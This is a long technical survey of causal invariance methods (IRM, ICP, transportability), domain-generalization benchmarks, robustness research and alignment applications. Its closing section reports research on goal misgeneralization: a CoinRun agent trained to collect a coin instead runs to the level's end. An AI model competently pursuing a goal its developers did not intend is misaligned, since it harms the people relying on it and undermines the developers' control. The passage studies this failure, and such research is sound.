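By 2026 even researchers who work on causal invariance accepted the main result of these comparisons. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, including Bareinboim, write that plain ERM frequently outperforms these methods on realistic benchmarks. They give two reasons: the training domains usually do not reveal which features are invariant, and even when they do, the invariant features may predict poorly in the target domain. Their paper studies a different setting, in which the learner has a few labeled examples from the target domain.

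Researchers continue to report gains from newer methods. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that requiring the same features to be stable in every domain discards too much. In their experiments with a fixed training budget, adding training domains first raised accuracy in the unseen domain and then lowered it. Their method divides the task among several sub-networks, each of which must be invariant across only some of the domains, and they report that it outperformed strong baselines on DomainBed datasets.

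They also prove that requiring exact invariance across more domains can only reduce the information that the features contain about the label. The method is meant to discard features like the color in Colored MNIST, but losing features that would have worked in the new domain is harmful. The theorem covers both kinds of loss, and a learner that sees only the training domains cannot tell them apart. The drop in accuracy suggests that some useful features were lost.

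Large pretrained models make such gains harder to interpret. A model trained on pictures and captions from the web has probably seen many cartoons, sketches and paintings, so a hidden DomainBed domain may not be new to it. In "Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?" (2025), Piotr Teterwak and colleagues split the DomainBed pictures by how closely a pretrained model already associated each one with the name of its class. Recent methods did very well on the closely associated pictures, but every method tested struggled on the rest. Much of the apparent progress on DomainBed may therefore come from pretraining rather than from better ways of handling several domains.

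### Matching features is not causal invariance

These comparisons are also hard to interpret because papers use the word "invariance" for different conditions. Nguyen's group uses it for features whose distribution given the label is the same in every domain, and counts IRM among the methods based on this idea. But IRM instead requires the average label given the features to be the same in every domain. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) lists matched features and invariant causal predictors as separate approaches.

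The two conditions can give different results for the same feature. In the earlier pneumonia example, coughing is as common in January as in August within both the sick and healthy groups, so a matching method accepts it. IRM rejects it because the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia rises from under 1 percent to about a third.

Conversely, IRM accepts the pollutant in the three-variable example, but a matching method rejects it even if it compares only equally ill people, because the variance of their exposure is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other. If the labels are equally common in every domain, features that pass the matching test also pass IRM's, but features that pass IRM's test can still fail the matching test.

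Neither condition establishes that a feature is a cause. Cheng and Li (2026) point out in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* that matching constrains only what we observe in each domain, not what would happen if someone changed a feature. A network's features also have no fixed meaning, because we can mix them in any reversible way and adjust the last layer to keep the same predictions. Changing "feature 3" would then mean something else.

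Cheng and Li divide the features into segments that should have the same meaning in every domain. They then overwrite one segment at a time and check whether the classifier still gives the right answer. They report better accuracy in new domains, but their test measures what the classifier depends on, which need not be what causes the label. If a cow classifier relies on grass in every training domain, overwriting the grass segment will produce mistakes in all of them, even though grass does not cause the label.

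CORAL's small lead in the DomainBed ranking is not evidence for causal invariance, because CORAL matches feature distributions. IRM and V-REx, the methods in that comparison closest to the causal idea, averaged 65.4 and 65.6 percent, compared with 66.6 for ERM.

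## What invariance methods took from transportability theory

Graph surgery, which starts from a selection diagram, is the only method described so far that clearly builds on transportability theory. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) and invariant risk minimization (IRM) share earlier sources with the theory, above all Haavelmo's idea of autonomy and Pearl's book *Causality*, but almost nothing in them comes from the theory itself. Papers by Bareinboim and his colleagues have since combined the two lines of work.

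### What the papers cite

Schölkopf and colleagues discussed transportability theory in 2012, a year after its first paper appeared, and called its notion of transportability "not general enough" for their purposes. In a selection diagram, a mechanism is invariant if the variable it produces is independent of the population, given that variable's causes. This definition excludes cases where the function stays the same but its noise changes. For these cases, Schölkopf's group proposed fitting one function to two datasets at once. The errors must be unrelated to the cause within each dataset, but their distribution may differ between datasets.

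The 2015 paper on ICP cites Pearl's book but none of the papers on transportability. Arjovsky and colleagues credit Pearl's do-calculus with showing which conditional distributions stay the same under an intervention. Transportability theory uses the do-calculus for the same purpose, but Arjovsky and colleagues do not mention the theory when they discuss causation and invariance.

Similar notation is weak evidence of borrowing. The context variables in Magliacane's independence proofs look much like the markers in a selection diagram, but Pearl and Bareinboim note that researchers had used such extra variables since 1993 to switch between experimental and observational data. They also cite Haavelmo's 1943 paper for representing an intervention by replacing an equation.

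### What each approach needs and returns

Kostin and colleagues describe invariance as a special case of transportability. A relation is transportable if we can compute it for the target from the available data, and invariant if we can copy it from the source.

| | Transportability theory | ICP and the subset search | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed beforehand | The causal diagram and which mechanisms may differ | Some set of inputs has the same relation to the label everywhere | Some features give the same average label everywhere |
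| Tested on data | At most some implications of the diagram | Whether a set of inputs is invariant across the training environments | Whether rescaling the prediction would reduce the error in any training environment |
| Output | A formula for the target, or a proof that none exists | Likely causes, or a predictor | A predictor |
| If nothing useful is invariant | May still combine parts of several relations | Returns nothing, or predicts the average | Trades accuracy against invariance, or ignores the input |

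Researchers can use transportability theory to determine whether a causal effect can be transported before they collect any data, because the answer depends only on the selection diagram and on what they plan to measure. Invariance methods need data from several environments. Both approaches rely on an assumption about the target, but researchers using a selection diagram specify it separately for each variable.

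### Combining parts of two populations

The pollutant example shows what an invariance method misses if it searches only for a relation that can be reused whole. Exposure X1 has variance 4 in every town, and all noise has variance 1. In a northern town, the illness is Y = X1 + noise and the symptom is X2 = Y + noise. In a southern town, people wear masks, so exposure has no effect on the illness and Y = noise. A drug used there also reverses the illness's effect on the symptom, so X2 = −Y + noise. The target town has no masks but uses the drug.

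Neither input has the same relation to the illness in the north as in the south, and nor do the two together. But each mechanism in the target also operates in one of the source towns, so the diagram gives

P*(y | x1, x2) ∝ Pᴺ(y | x1) × Pˢ(x2 | y),

where N and S stand for north and south. The first factor predicts that Y is X1, and the second that it is −X2. Both are equally precise, so the best prediction is halfway between them.

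| Rule | Prediction | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Average illness | 0 | 5 |
| Both inputs, fitted in the north | (X1 + X2)/2 | 6.5 |
| Both inputs, fitted in the south | −X2/2 | 1.5 |
| Exposure only, fitted in the north | X1 | 1 |
| Parts from both towns | (X1 − X2)/2 | 0.5 |

A search for invariant inputs would reject the northern rule for exposure because it fails in the south, even though it works in the target. To do better, we have to know which mechanisms each town shares with the target.

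### When only the noise changes

In the original version of the example, the noise in the illness has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A selection diagram marks the illness as changed, so under transportability theory we can't transfer anything about how illness depends on exposure without labels from the target environment. IRM can keep the rule that illness equals exposure, because it assumes only that the average illness at a given exposure is stable and allows the noise to vary.

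IRM is correct in this example for predicting the average, and the selection diagram is too restrictive. But a marker in the diagram also allows for changes that would make IRM's predictions worse. If everyone in the new town were 5 units sicker at the same exposure, the rule's squared error would rise by 25. IRM assumes this does not happen, and a standard selection diagram cannot express that assumption.

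The marker matters to anyone who needs more than the average. With Gaussian noise of variance 10, the illness lies within 6.2 units of the prediction 95 percent of the time. If the variance rises to 20, the same interval contains only 83 percent of cases. Like transportability theory, ICP would reject the rule, whereas IRM allows the kind of invariance that Schölkopf's group had found missing in 2012.

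### Partial transportability

A diagram that doesn't determine a rule's error in the target may still limit how large the error can be. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) showed how to compute the largest error consistent with both the source data and the diagram.

With one yes-or-no input and a yes-or-no label, the label can respond to the input in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as the input, or the opposite. Whatever the hidden noise is, it amounts to a random choice among these four. The unknown mechanism therefore reduces to a few probabilities, which must reproduce the source data and be equal in any two populations that share the mechanism. Finding the worst case is then a standard optimization problem. For larger problems, the method uses a neural network for each mechanism. If a source shares a whole group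 of mechanisms with the target, the method copies that group from the source and searches only over the rest.

One of their examples shows why an input need not be a cause of the label to predict it reliably when the domain changes. The label depends on ten causes and a hidden factor, which also affects another input, W. A rule that uses the causes and W has error rates of 1 and 4 percent in the two source domains, but 49 percent in one possible target domain, because the mechanism that generates W has changed. A rule that uses only the causes has an error rate of 20 percent in every domain. Another input, Z, is an effect of the label and matches it 90 percent of the time. The mechanism that generates Z is the same in every domain, and predicting from Z alone gives error rates of 3 to 5 percent.

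To find the rule with the smallest worst-case error, Jalaldoust and colleagues alternate between two steps. An adversary constructs the target, among those the diagram allows, on which the current rule does worst. A learner then looks for the rule that does best on all the targets constructed so far. On Colored MNIST, the first target linked green to one label. The learner used this link, so the adversary reversed it, and the learner then had to rely on the digit. The final rule had a worst-case error of about 25 percent, the best possible. IRM had a worst-case error of 65 percent and ordinary training (ERM) 95 percent, while random guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because their method received a diagram showing that only the color's mechanism could change, whereas IRM has to learn that from the data.

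### Representation transplants

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, tried to get similar protection without a detailed diagram of the inputs. They assume that a hidden factor U affects both the input and the label. A prediction in domain s then has two parts:

Pˢ(y | x) = Σ Pˢ(u | x) P(y | x, u).

*Abduction* means inferring the hidden factor from the input, and *deduction* means predicting the label from the input and that factor. Only abduction may change between domains.

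In the running example, people with different moral values answer questions such as whether to test a risky drug on a volunteer. Suppose 70 percent of them care mainly about outcomes, and 80 percent of that group would test the drug, compared with 20 percent of the others. Overall, 62 percent would test it. The same figure could come from two groups of equal size, with 94 and 30 percent in favor. The source data fit both explanations, which lead to different predictions for a panel with another mix of values.

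A *representation transplant* is a linear change to a network's features that alters what they indicate about the hidden factor but does not change the deduction part. An adversary uses such changes to construct possible targets, and the learner adjusts the network's last layer to do well on the worst of them. Under an additional condition on the distributions, the part of the features that transplants do not change is provably an invariant representation of the kind IRM is designed to find.

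On the Colored MNIST domain with reversed colors, the method reached 76 percent accuracy, while ERM, IRM and the other methods in the comparison stayed near 10 percent. It did this with settings chosen only on the training domains, the rule under which IRM had failed in DomainBed. The results on ordinary pictures were mixed:

- On PACS, it scored 84.6 percent, below ERM's 85.5.
- On Office-Home, it scored 69.3 percent, above ERM's 66.5 and CORAL's 68.7.

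The baseline figures come from the DomainBed study, not from new runs of those methods. The network compared against them was pretrained with AugMix, which distorts the training images, so this pretraining may explain some of the gain on Office-Home.

The method is guaranteed to achieve the lowest worst-case error only with unlimited source data and perfect optimization. The guarantee also requires every transplanted feature vector to correspond to an input that could occur in the target, which nobody can check without target data. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that PACS breaks another assumption, because drawing style may affect both how a picture looks and which category it seems to show.

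### How much a few target labels can help

A few labeled examples from the target can replace some of these assumptions. Kostin and colleagues study this setting for linear regression with plenty of source data. They use causal knowledge to list the sets of inputs that may be invariant, then fit a candidate rule to the source data for each set. The list is longer when researchers know less. If they know the diagram and its markers, and there are no hidden common causes, the list has only one set, which contains every input except those effects of the label whose mechanisms changed and anything downstream of them.

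Their example has two causes of skin cancer, X1 and X2, and two symptoms, X3 and X4:

Y = X1 + X2 + noise, X3 = Y + noise, X4 = Y + noise.

All variances on the right, including those of the two causes, are 1. In the target, both causes and the first symptom shift by t, but the mechanism of X4 stays the same.

| Inputs | Error at t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
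| Both causes and X4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

If the two training environments differ only in X1, ICP returns X1, which is a true cause of the label but a poor predictor once X2 shifts too. IRM uses all four inputs, because their joint relation to the label is the same in both environments. Eight sets of inputs pass the invariance tests, including the best one, but choosing the best one requires target labels.

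The number of labels needed depends on the gap in target error between the best candidate and its rivals. Suppose the predictions of two rules always differ by d, and one of the rules is right. The wrong rule's extra squared error is d². If the labels have noise of variance 1, the average of n labels is typically off by about 1/√n, so telling the rules apart takes roughly 1/d² labels, or one divided by the gap. For a gap of 0.01, that is about 100 labels. With far fewer, no algorithm can reliably tell which rule is right, because the data look much the same either way.

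With more candidates, there is a greater chance that a bad one looks good by luck. Large flukes are exponentially rare, so the necessary allowance grows slowly. Kostin's group proved that a gap of about

log(number of candidates) / (number of target labels)

is enough, up to a constant factor, if the best candidate is itself accurate. For all 1,024 subsets of ten inputs, the logarithm is about 7. They proved that no method can do better only for two candidates, where the logarithm is itself just a constant. Whether longer lists really require the logarithm is still open.

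Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target labels may require a much larger gap, of order 1/√n. The procedure first fits a regression to half of the target labels and discards candidates far from it. It then combines the remaining candidates using the other half, discards those far from the combination, and repeats. If the first step discards every candidate, the procedure returns the regression fitted to the target, so bad causal knowledge can't do much harm. But the guarantee requires somewhat more target labels than inputs, so it doesn't cover very small samples when there are many inputs.

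Larger shifts make the choice easier. In the skin cancer example, the gap between using all four inputs and leaving out X3 is 0.02 at t = 1.3 and 0.83 at t = 3, so choosing between these two rules takes about 40 times as many labels at the smaller shift. A wrong choice between them also does little harm when the gap is small. In simulations that started from the eight sets, four target labels were too few to remove the bad candidates at medium shifts, while eight labels gave much lower errors.

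The list of candidate input sets may be hard to shorten in practice. When Kostin's group predicted one gene's activity from that of nine others, ICP's tests rejected every set of inputs, probably because of hidden common causes. The group had to start from all 512 subsets of the nine genes, with no causal knowledge to rule any out.

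## Why robustness research chose benchmarks, augmentation and larger datasets

In 2016, three years before invariant risk minimization (IRM), AI safety researchers listed causal methods among the possible solutions to distribution shift. Robustness researchers mostly used standard tests, altered training images and larger datasets instead.

### The 2016 safety agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems about accidents, including distribution shift. Its running example is a cleaning robot that learns to use harsh chemicals in a factory and could then do damage with them in an office. Amodei and colleagues wanted such a system to do well in most new settings, and to recognize when it was doing badly so that it could act cautiously or ask a person.

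Amodei's group first considered covariate shift, the assumption that the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. Under this assumption, one can weight each training example by p*(x)/p(x), the ratio of its input's probability in the new setting to its probability in training. If the two settings differ a lot, the weights become extreme and a few examples can dominate the result. The group also objected that nobody can test the assumption without labels from the new setting, so a system could fail without anyone noticing.

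The passage whose heading mentions "causal identification" is about *partially specified models*, which make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. Its example is a regression,

Y = w·X + noise, where the noise averages zero at every value of X.

This is enough to estimate w, and the same w stays optimal if the distribution of X changes. IRM was later designed to learn features with the same property. Causal identification, or working out a causal effect from data and assumptions, is not discussed beyond a mention of instrumental variables.

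Amodei's group also suggested training on several distributions at once, and described distribution shift as a kind of counterfactual question about what would have happened if the world had been different. They cited work by Pearl, Bottou and Peters, but no papers on transportability or invariant causal prediction (ICP). They warned that counterfactual methods still had to scale to complex, high-dimensional data, and that partially specified models might work only in simple situations.

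### Corrupted images

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that anyone could run on a trained image classifier. They took the validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, at five levels of severity. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how networks handle new ones. Earlier studies had found that training on one kind of blur did not protect a network against others.

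A network's score for each corruption is

100 × (sum of its error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates),

where AlexNet is a classifier from 2012. The final score is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scored 76.7 to AlexNet's 100. But it also made fewer errors on clean pictures, 23.9 percent compared with 43.5. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much corruption *raised* the error, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Years of progress had made networks more accurate but hardly more robust.

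Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped for networks that would not rely on spurious correlations, which was also the aim of IRM. However, their test covers only some of the ways pictures vary. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the test has no rotations, shifted pictures or partly hidden objects.

### Training on altered images

*Data augmentation* means training on altered copies of the examples. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed a version with three steps:

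1. Make three altered copies of a picture, applying one to three random operations to each, such as rotating it or reducing the number of color levels.
2. Average the copies with random weights, then average the result with the original.
3. Repeat this to get a second mixture, and penalize the network if its predictions for the original and the two mixtures differ.

The network minimizes

loss(p₀, y) + λ·JS(p₀, p₁, p₂),

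where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are its predictions for the three versions. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the predictions are identical.

Although the researchers left out operations that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's score from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean pictures from 23.9 to 22.4 percent. The starting score of 80.6 differs from the 76.7 above, so gaps of a few points between papers may mean little. On a smaller collection of corrupted pictures, random operations alone cut the error from 26.9 to 17.0 percent. Adding the mixing and the penalty cut it to 11.2 percent, so most of the gain came from variety in the training pictures.

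### Do the gains carry over to real shifts?

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They wanted to know whether robustness to artificial corruptions also helps with new, unaltered images.

They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent after a shift, and another's falls from 90 to 76. The second is still more accurate, but it loses much more. Taori's group used standard models to fit a curve, β, that predicts accuracy after the shift from ordinary accuracy. They then defined

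effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − β(ordinary accuracy).

A model with an effective robustness of zero does only as well as its ordinary accuracy predicts.

Most methods designed to improve robustness had close to zero effective robustness on the natural shifts. One of these shifts was ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had collected by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet's. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness to corruptions. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points. A different model, trained on 300 times as much data as usual, showed no gain. Taori's group concluded that robustness to real shifts would probably require new algorithms.

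Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the claim that gains on artificial tests don't carry over to real-world data. They collected four new datasets. One, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including drawings, sculptures and toys. Another has pictures of storefronts, with North American ones for training and French ones among the tests. They also introduced DeepAugment, which alters pictures by passing them through a randomly distorted image-processing network. The table gives error rates in percent.

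| Network | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Storefronts, North America | Storefronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| With ten times as much labeled data | 7.0 | 62.8 | – | – |
| With AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| With both augmentations | 8.0 | 53.2 | – | – |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8 | 58.7 | – | – |

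Augmentation helped with unfamiliar textures and styles but barely helped with French storefronts, whose architecture looks different. No method the group tested helped with every shift.

The two groups disagree less than it seems, because one method can make a large gain on one test even when the correlation across many methods and tests is weak. In a later version of their paper, Taori and colleagues also analyzed ImageNet-R and found that both augmentations combined had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it.

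### CLIP and the role of its training data

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues soon reported much larger gains than the small ones Taori had found from more data. They trained a model called CLIP to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the best match, so it needs no labeled ImageNet pictures. On seven natural shifts, it closed up to 75 percent of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy after the shift.

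The researchers then fitted a new classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4 percent, but average accuracy under the shifts fell slightly. They reasoned that a model never trained on ImageNet can't exploit correlations that hold only there, though it can exploit any that the web and the test pictures share. The 9.2-point gain may have come from correlations specific to ImageNet, but Radford's group said they were not confident whether it did.

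In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of data, the choice of pictures, the captions, the phrases used for testing and the training objective. They tracked down the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on the captions and another on the class labels. The two networks were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than CLIP.

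In another experiment, they used 15 million pictures from the photo site Flickr. One network learned first from the pictures alone, then from class names found in about 11 percent of the captions. Its accuracy was 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent under the shifts. A CLIP model trained on the same pictures with all their captions reached 37.9 and 19.9 percent.

Fang's group concluded that CLIP is robust almost entirely because its training pictures are varied, and that captions help mainly by making such pictures easy to collect without labeling. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of pictures matters, but they do not separate the effect of variety from the effects of other differences between Flickr and ImageNet. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reopened the question of whether captions themselves improve robustness.

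Some of these tests, like those in DomainBed, may use kinds of images that a model trained on the web has already seen. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures reduced one network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5 to 24.2 percent, but Hendrycks's group noted that Instagram has many drawings and paintings. The 2025 tests of vision-language models also showed that more data has not removed spurious correlations.

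### What later safety agendas asked for

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, 2021) lists robustness as one of four priorities, along with monitoring, alignment and the wider systems in which people use AI. The robustness section covers rare, extreme events and deliberate attacks. It proposes harder benchmarks, simulated data, new kinds of augmentation and models that adapt after deployment, but does not mention causal invariance. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written the 2016 agenda, so they knew of its causal suggestions.

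The 2021 agenda did not rely on ever-larger datasets either, noting that self-driving systems still fail in rare road situations after training on enormous amounts of driving data. It left out the causal approach to distribution shift, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which summarizes both agendas, still lists robustness to such shift among the challenges.

### Why did invariance play so small a part?

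Robustness researchers rarely explained why they did not use invariance methods, so most explanations have to be inferred from what they did.

Robustness researchers may not have switched to causal invariance methods later because those methods did not work well enough. By 2021 augmentation and web data had raised scores on robustness tests, while IRM had failed to beat ordinary training in DomainBed and WILDS. Taori and colleagues noted that the DomainBed result resembled their own, but their collection included no domain generalization methods, so they did not test this directly. Weak performance can't explain the researchers' first choices, because ImageNet-C came out four months before IRM, and AugMix came out before anyone had run a large test of IRM.

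Missing environment labels probably also explain part of this choice, but not all of it. IRM needs training data divided into environments, such as hospitals or countries, and image collections seldom record them. ImageNet, for example, has no such division. But the storefront data recorded the country, year and camera for each picture, and the researchers still trained on a single combination of the three and used the labels only to create tests.

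Amodei's group doubted that counterfactual methods were ready for high-dimensional data, and Arjovsky made a similar objection to ICP. These objections are good reasons not to use transportability theory or ICP on photographs, but they don't apply to IRM, which needs no causal graph.

Some of the practical advantages of benchmarks are also documented. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a shared test so that researchers could not change the goal or report only favorable results. Such a test also works on any trained classifier, which let Taori and colleagues compare 204 models. They left out distributionally robust optimization, a robust training method, because they knew of no ImageNet model trained with it. IRM probably faced the same obstacle, since it requires dividing the data into environments and training a new network.

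Finally, safety researchers worry most about shifts that nobody has foreseen. The AugMix paper and the 2021 agenda both state the aim of handling such shifts. Invariance methods seem poorly suited to this, because they can reject a correlation only if it varied during training. But augmentation has a similar limit, as the French storefronts showed, so unforeseen shifts are not a reason to prefer it.

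The practical reasons seem the strongest: shared tests made progress easy to measure, and augmentation and data produced that progress without requiring environments.

Some supporters of causal methods think the field chose wrongly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that larger models and more data will not solve distribution shift, and that the training objective has to change. CLIP is evidence against the strongest form of this claim, since changing the data closed most of the gap on several tests. But those tests measure average accuracy on particular shifts, so a model can do well on them while relying on correlations that a different shift would break.

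### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

Others hold that robustness research did use causal invariance, in another form. Maximilian Ilse, Jakub Tomczak and Patrick Forré argued in "Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions" (2020) that altering an image can simulate an intervention on whatever produced its irrelevant features. The developers of AugMix did not describe their method this way.

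The formal argument starts from a model of how pictures arise:

x = g(c, s),

where c is the content that determines the label, perhaps with some noise, and s is a nuisance, such as color or lighting. In the training data, s may be correlated with the label. An alteration t simulates an intervention on s if

t(g(c, s)) = g(c, s′).

In other words, altering the finished picture gives the same result as producing it again with a different nuisance value s′. If we choose s′ at random, without regard to the content or the label, the altered pictures have the distribution

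P(c, y) × P(s′).

After augmentation, the nuisance contains no information about the label. With enough data, a model trained in the ordinary way therefore learns to predict from the content alone, as long as the content can be determined from the picture. Augmentation creates the kind of environment that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues had to assume could exist for their worst-case guarantee.

Colored MNIST shows how well augmentation can work. If we recolor every training digit red or green by a coin toss, color no longer predicts the label. Ordinary training then has to use shape, which can predict the label with 75 percent accuracy whatever the colors in the test set. This method needs no environments or penalty, but we have to know beforehand that color is the nuisance, which IRM was supposed to discover.

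The alteration also has to break the correlation completely. If we recolor only half the pictures, the average rate at which color matches the label falls from 85 percent in the original training data to 67.5 percent. For a digit between 5 and 9, the probability that the label is 1 is still 86 percent if the digit is red and 59 percent if it is green. A penalty like AugMix's can remove the rest of this dependence, because it directly penalizes the network for changing its prediction when the color changes.

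Treating a useful feature as a nuisance can do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues show in the AugMix paper that changing the colors of a bird in an image can make it look like a different species, so a network trained to ignore color would lose information it needs.

The most serious limit of augmentation is that we can simulate only the interventions we know how to perform on a picture. In 2021 Julius von Kügelgen, Schölkopf and others proved that, under certain conditions, training a network to give altered copies of a picture the same features recovers the content, up to a reversible recoding. But "content" in their theorem means whatever the alterations leave unchanged. Rotating or blurring a picture of a cow in a pasture does not replace the grass with sand, so the grass counts as content too. We could replace the grass by pasting the cow onto a beach, but we would need to know which pixels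 belong to the cow.

Choosing an augmentation is closer to drawing a selection diagram than to using IRM. The researcher decides which mechanism may change, as when placing a marker in the diagram, and the network learns to ignore the results of that mechanism. Robustness research pursued invariance in this form, but it relied on people to identify the nuisances.

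## Where alignment research used causal invariance

Alignment researchers have mentioned causal invariance more often than they have used it. They try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including in situations not seen in training. A system may instead learn a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards in training, and causal invariance should prevent this kind of mistake.

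### Causal confusion in imitation learning

In *imitation learning*, an agent learns to predict what an expert would do in each situation, then acts on its predictions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on, even though braking causes the light. If we cover the dashboard, the network has to brake in response to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

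Ordinary tests would not reveal the mistake. Suppose the driver brakes once every 1,000 video frames, for 20 frames at a time, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame afterwards, so it matches the driver 99.8 percent of the time. But a car following this rule on the road would never brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

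More information can therefore make imitation worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that compared two networks in a realistic driving game, one of which received the car's recent path as an extra input. That network predicted the driver's actions better on held-out recordings, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other network did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with the other's 3.4.

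De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train a single network to act on any subset of the input variables, then try different subsets in the environment and favor the variables that went with high rewards. In another version, they asked the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. They tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, after adding the agent's previous action to its input. In the control tasks, the first version found the right variables within tens of trial runs. They acknowledged that they had validated the method only in simple, artificial settings.

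*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addressed a common case, agents that repeat their previous action. Its method needs no trial runs but requires knowing beforehand that the previous action is the misleading input. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and says each known case has needed its own fix. It also cites researchers who blame covariate shift instead. Both descriptions fit the braking example, because the expert's response to a given picture stays the same, but the agent's failure to brake leads to pictures that were rare in training, with a pedestrian close ahead and the light off.

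### Invariant prediction for agents

In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) applied invariant causal prediction (ICP) to *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They assumed that the environments differ in what the agent observes but not in how the world works or what earns a reward.

An agent needs more than the direct causes of its reward. When it balances a pole on a cart, the reward at each moment depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but future rewards also depend on how fast both are moving. The method therefore uses ICP to find the causes of the reward, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

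For images, Zhang's group used a different method, closer to feature matching than to ICP. It learns features that do not reveal which training environment an image came from. A model trained this way on two background colors predicted the movements of a simulated cheetah against new backgrounds better than a model trained on the pooled data. The group also tried invariant risk minimization (IRM) and found it "very brittle to tune".

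In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) adapted the game version of IRM by replacing each environment's classifier with a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions.

| Task | Training environments | Test environment | Ordinary training | Invariant policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control with 1,000 distracting inputs (cost, lower is better) | 5 sets of distractors | New distractors | 78.6 | 52.3 |
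| Fetching a key to open a door (reward) | Red and green keys | Grey keys | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Robot opening a door (success rate) | Hinge friction of 0 and 0.1 | Friction of 1.5 | 78.2% | 81.0% |

The gain is large only in the linear problem, where the best possible cost is 32.1. In the door task, success rates typically varied by about 13 points between the five training runs, so the three-point gain could easily be chance.

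### CoinRun and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied what they call *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that loses its abilities may cause accidents, but one that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can do much more harm.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

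Even the agent's estimate of future reward did not match its behavior. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

In the terms used for image classifiers, the end of the level is a spurious feature. Reaching it and touching the coin predict the reward equally well in training, so the data do not determine which one the agent should seek. A second training environment with coins in random places would distinguish them, because touching the coin would still always earn the reward but reaching the end often would not.

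An invariance method could use this difference, but ordinary training can too, because the coin in CoinRun never fails and is therefore the better predictor in the pooled data. In Colored MNIST, color remains the better predictor when we pool the environments, so ordinary training relies on it.

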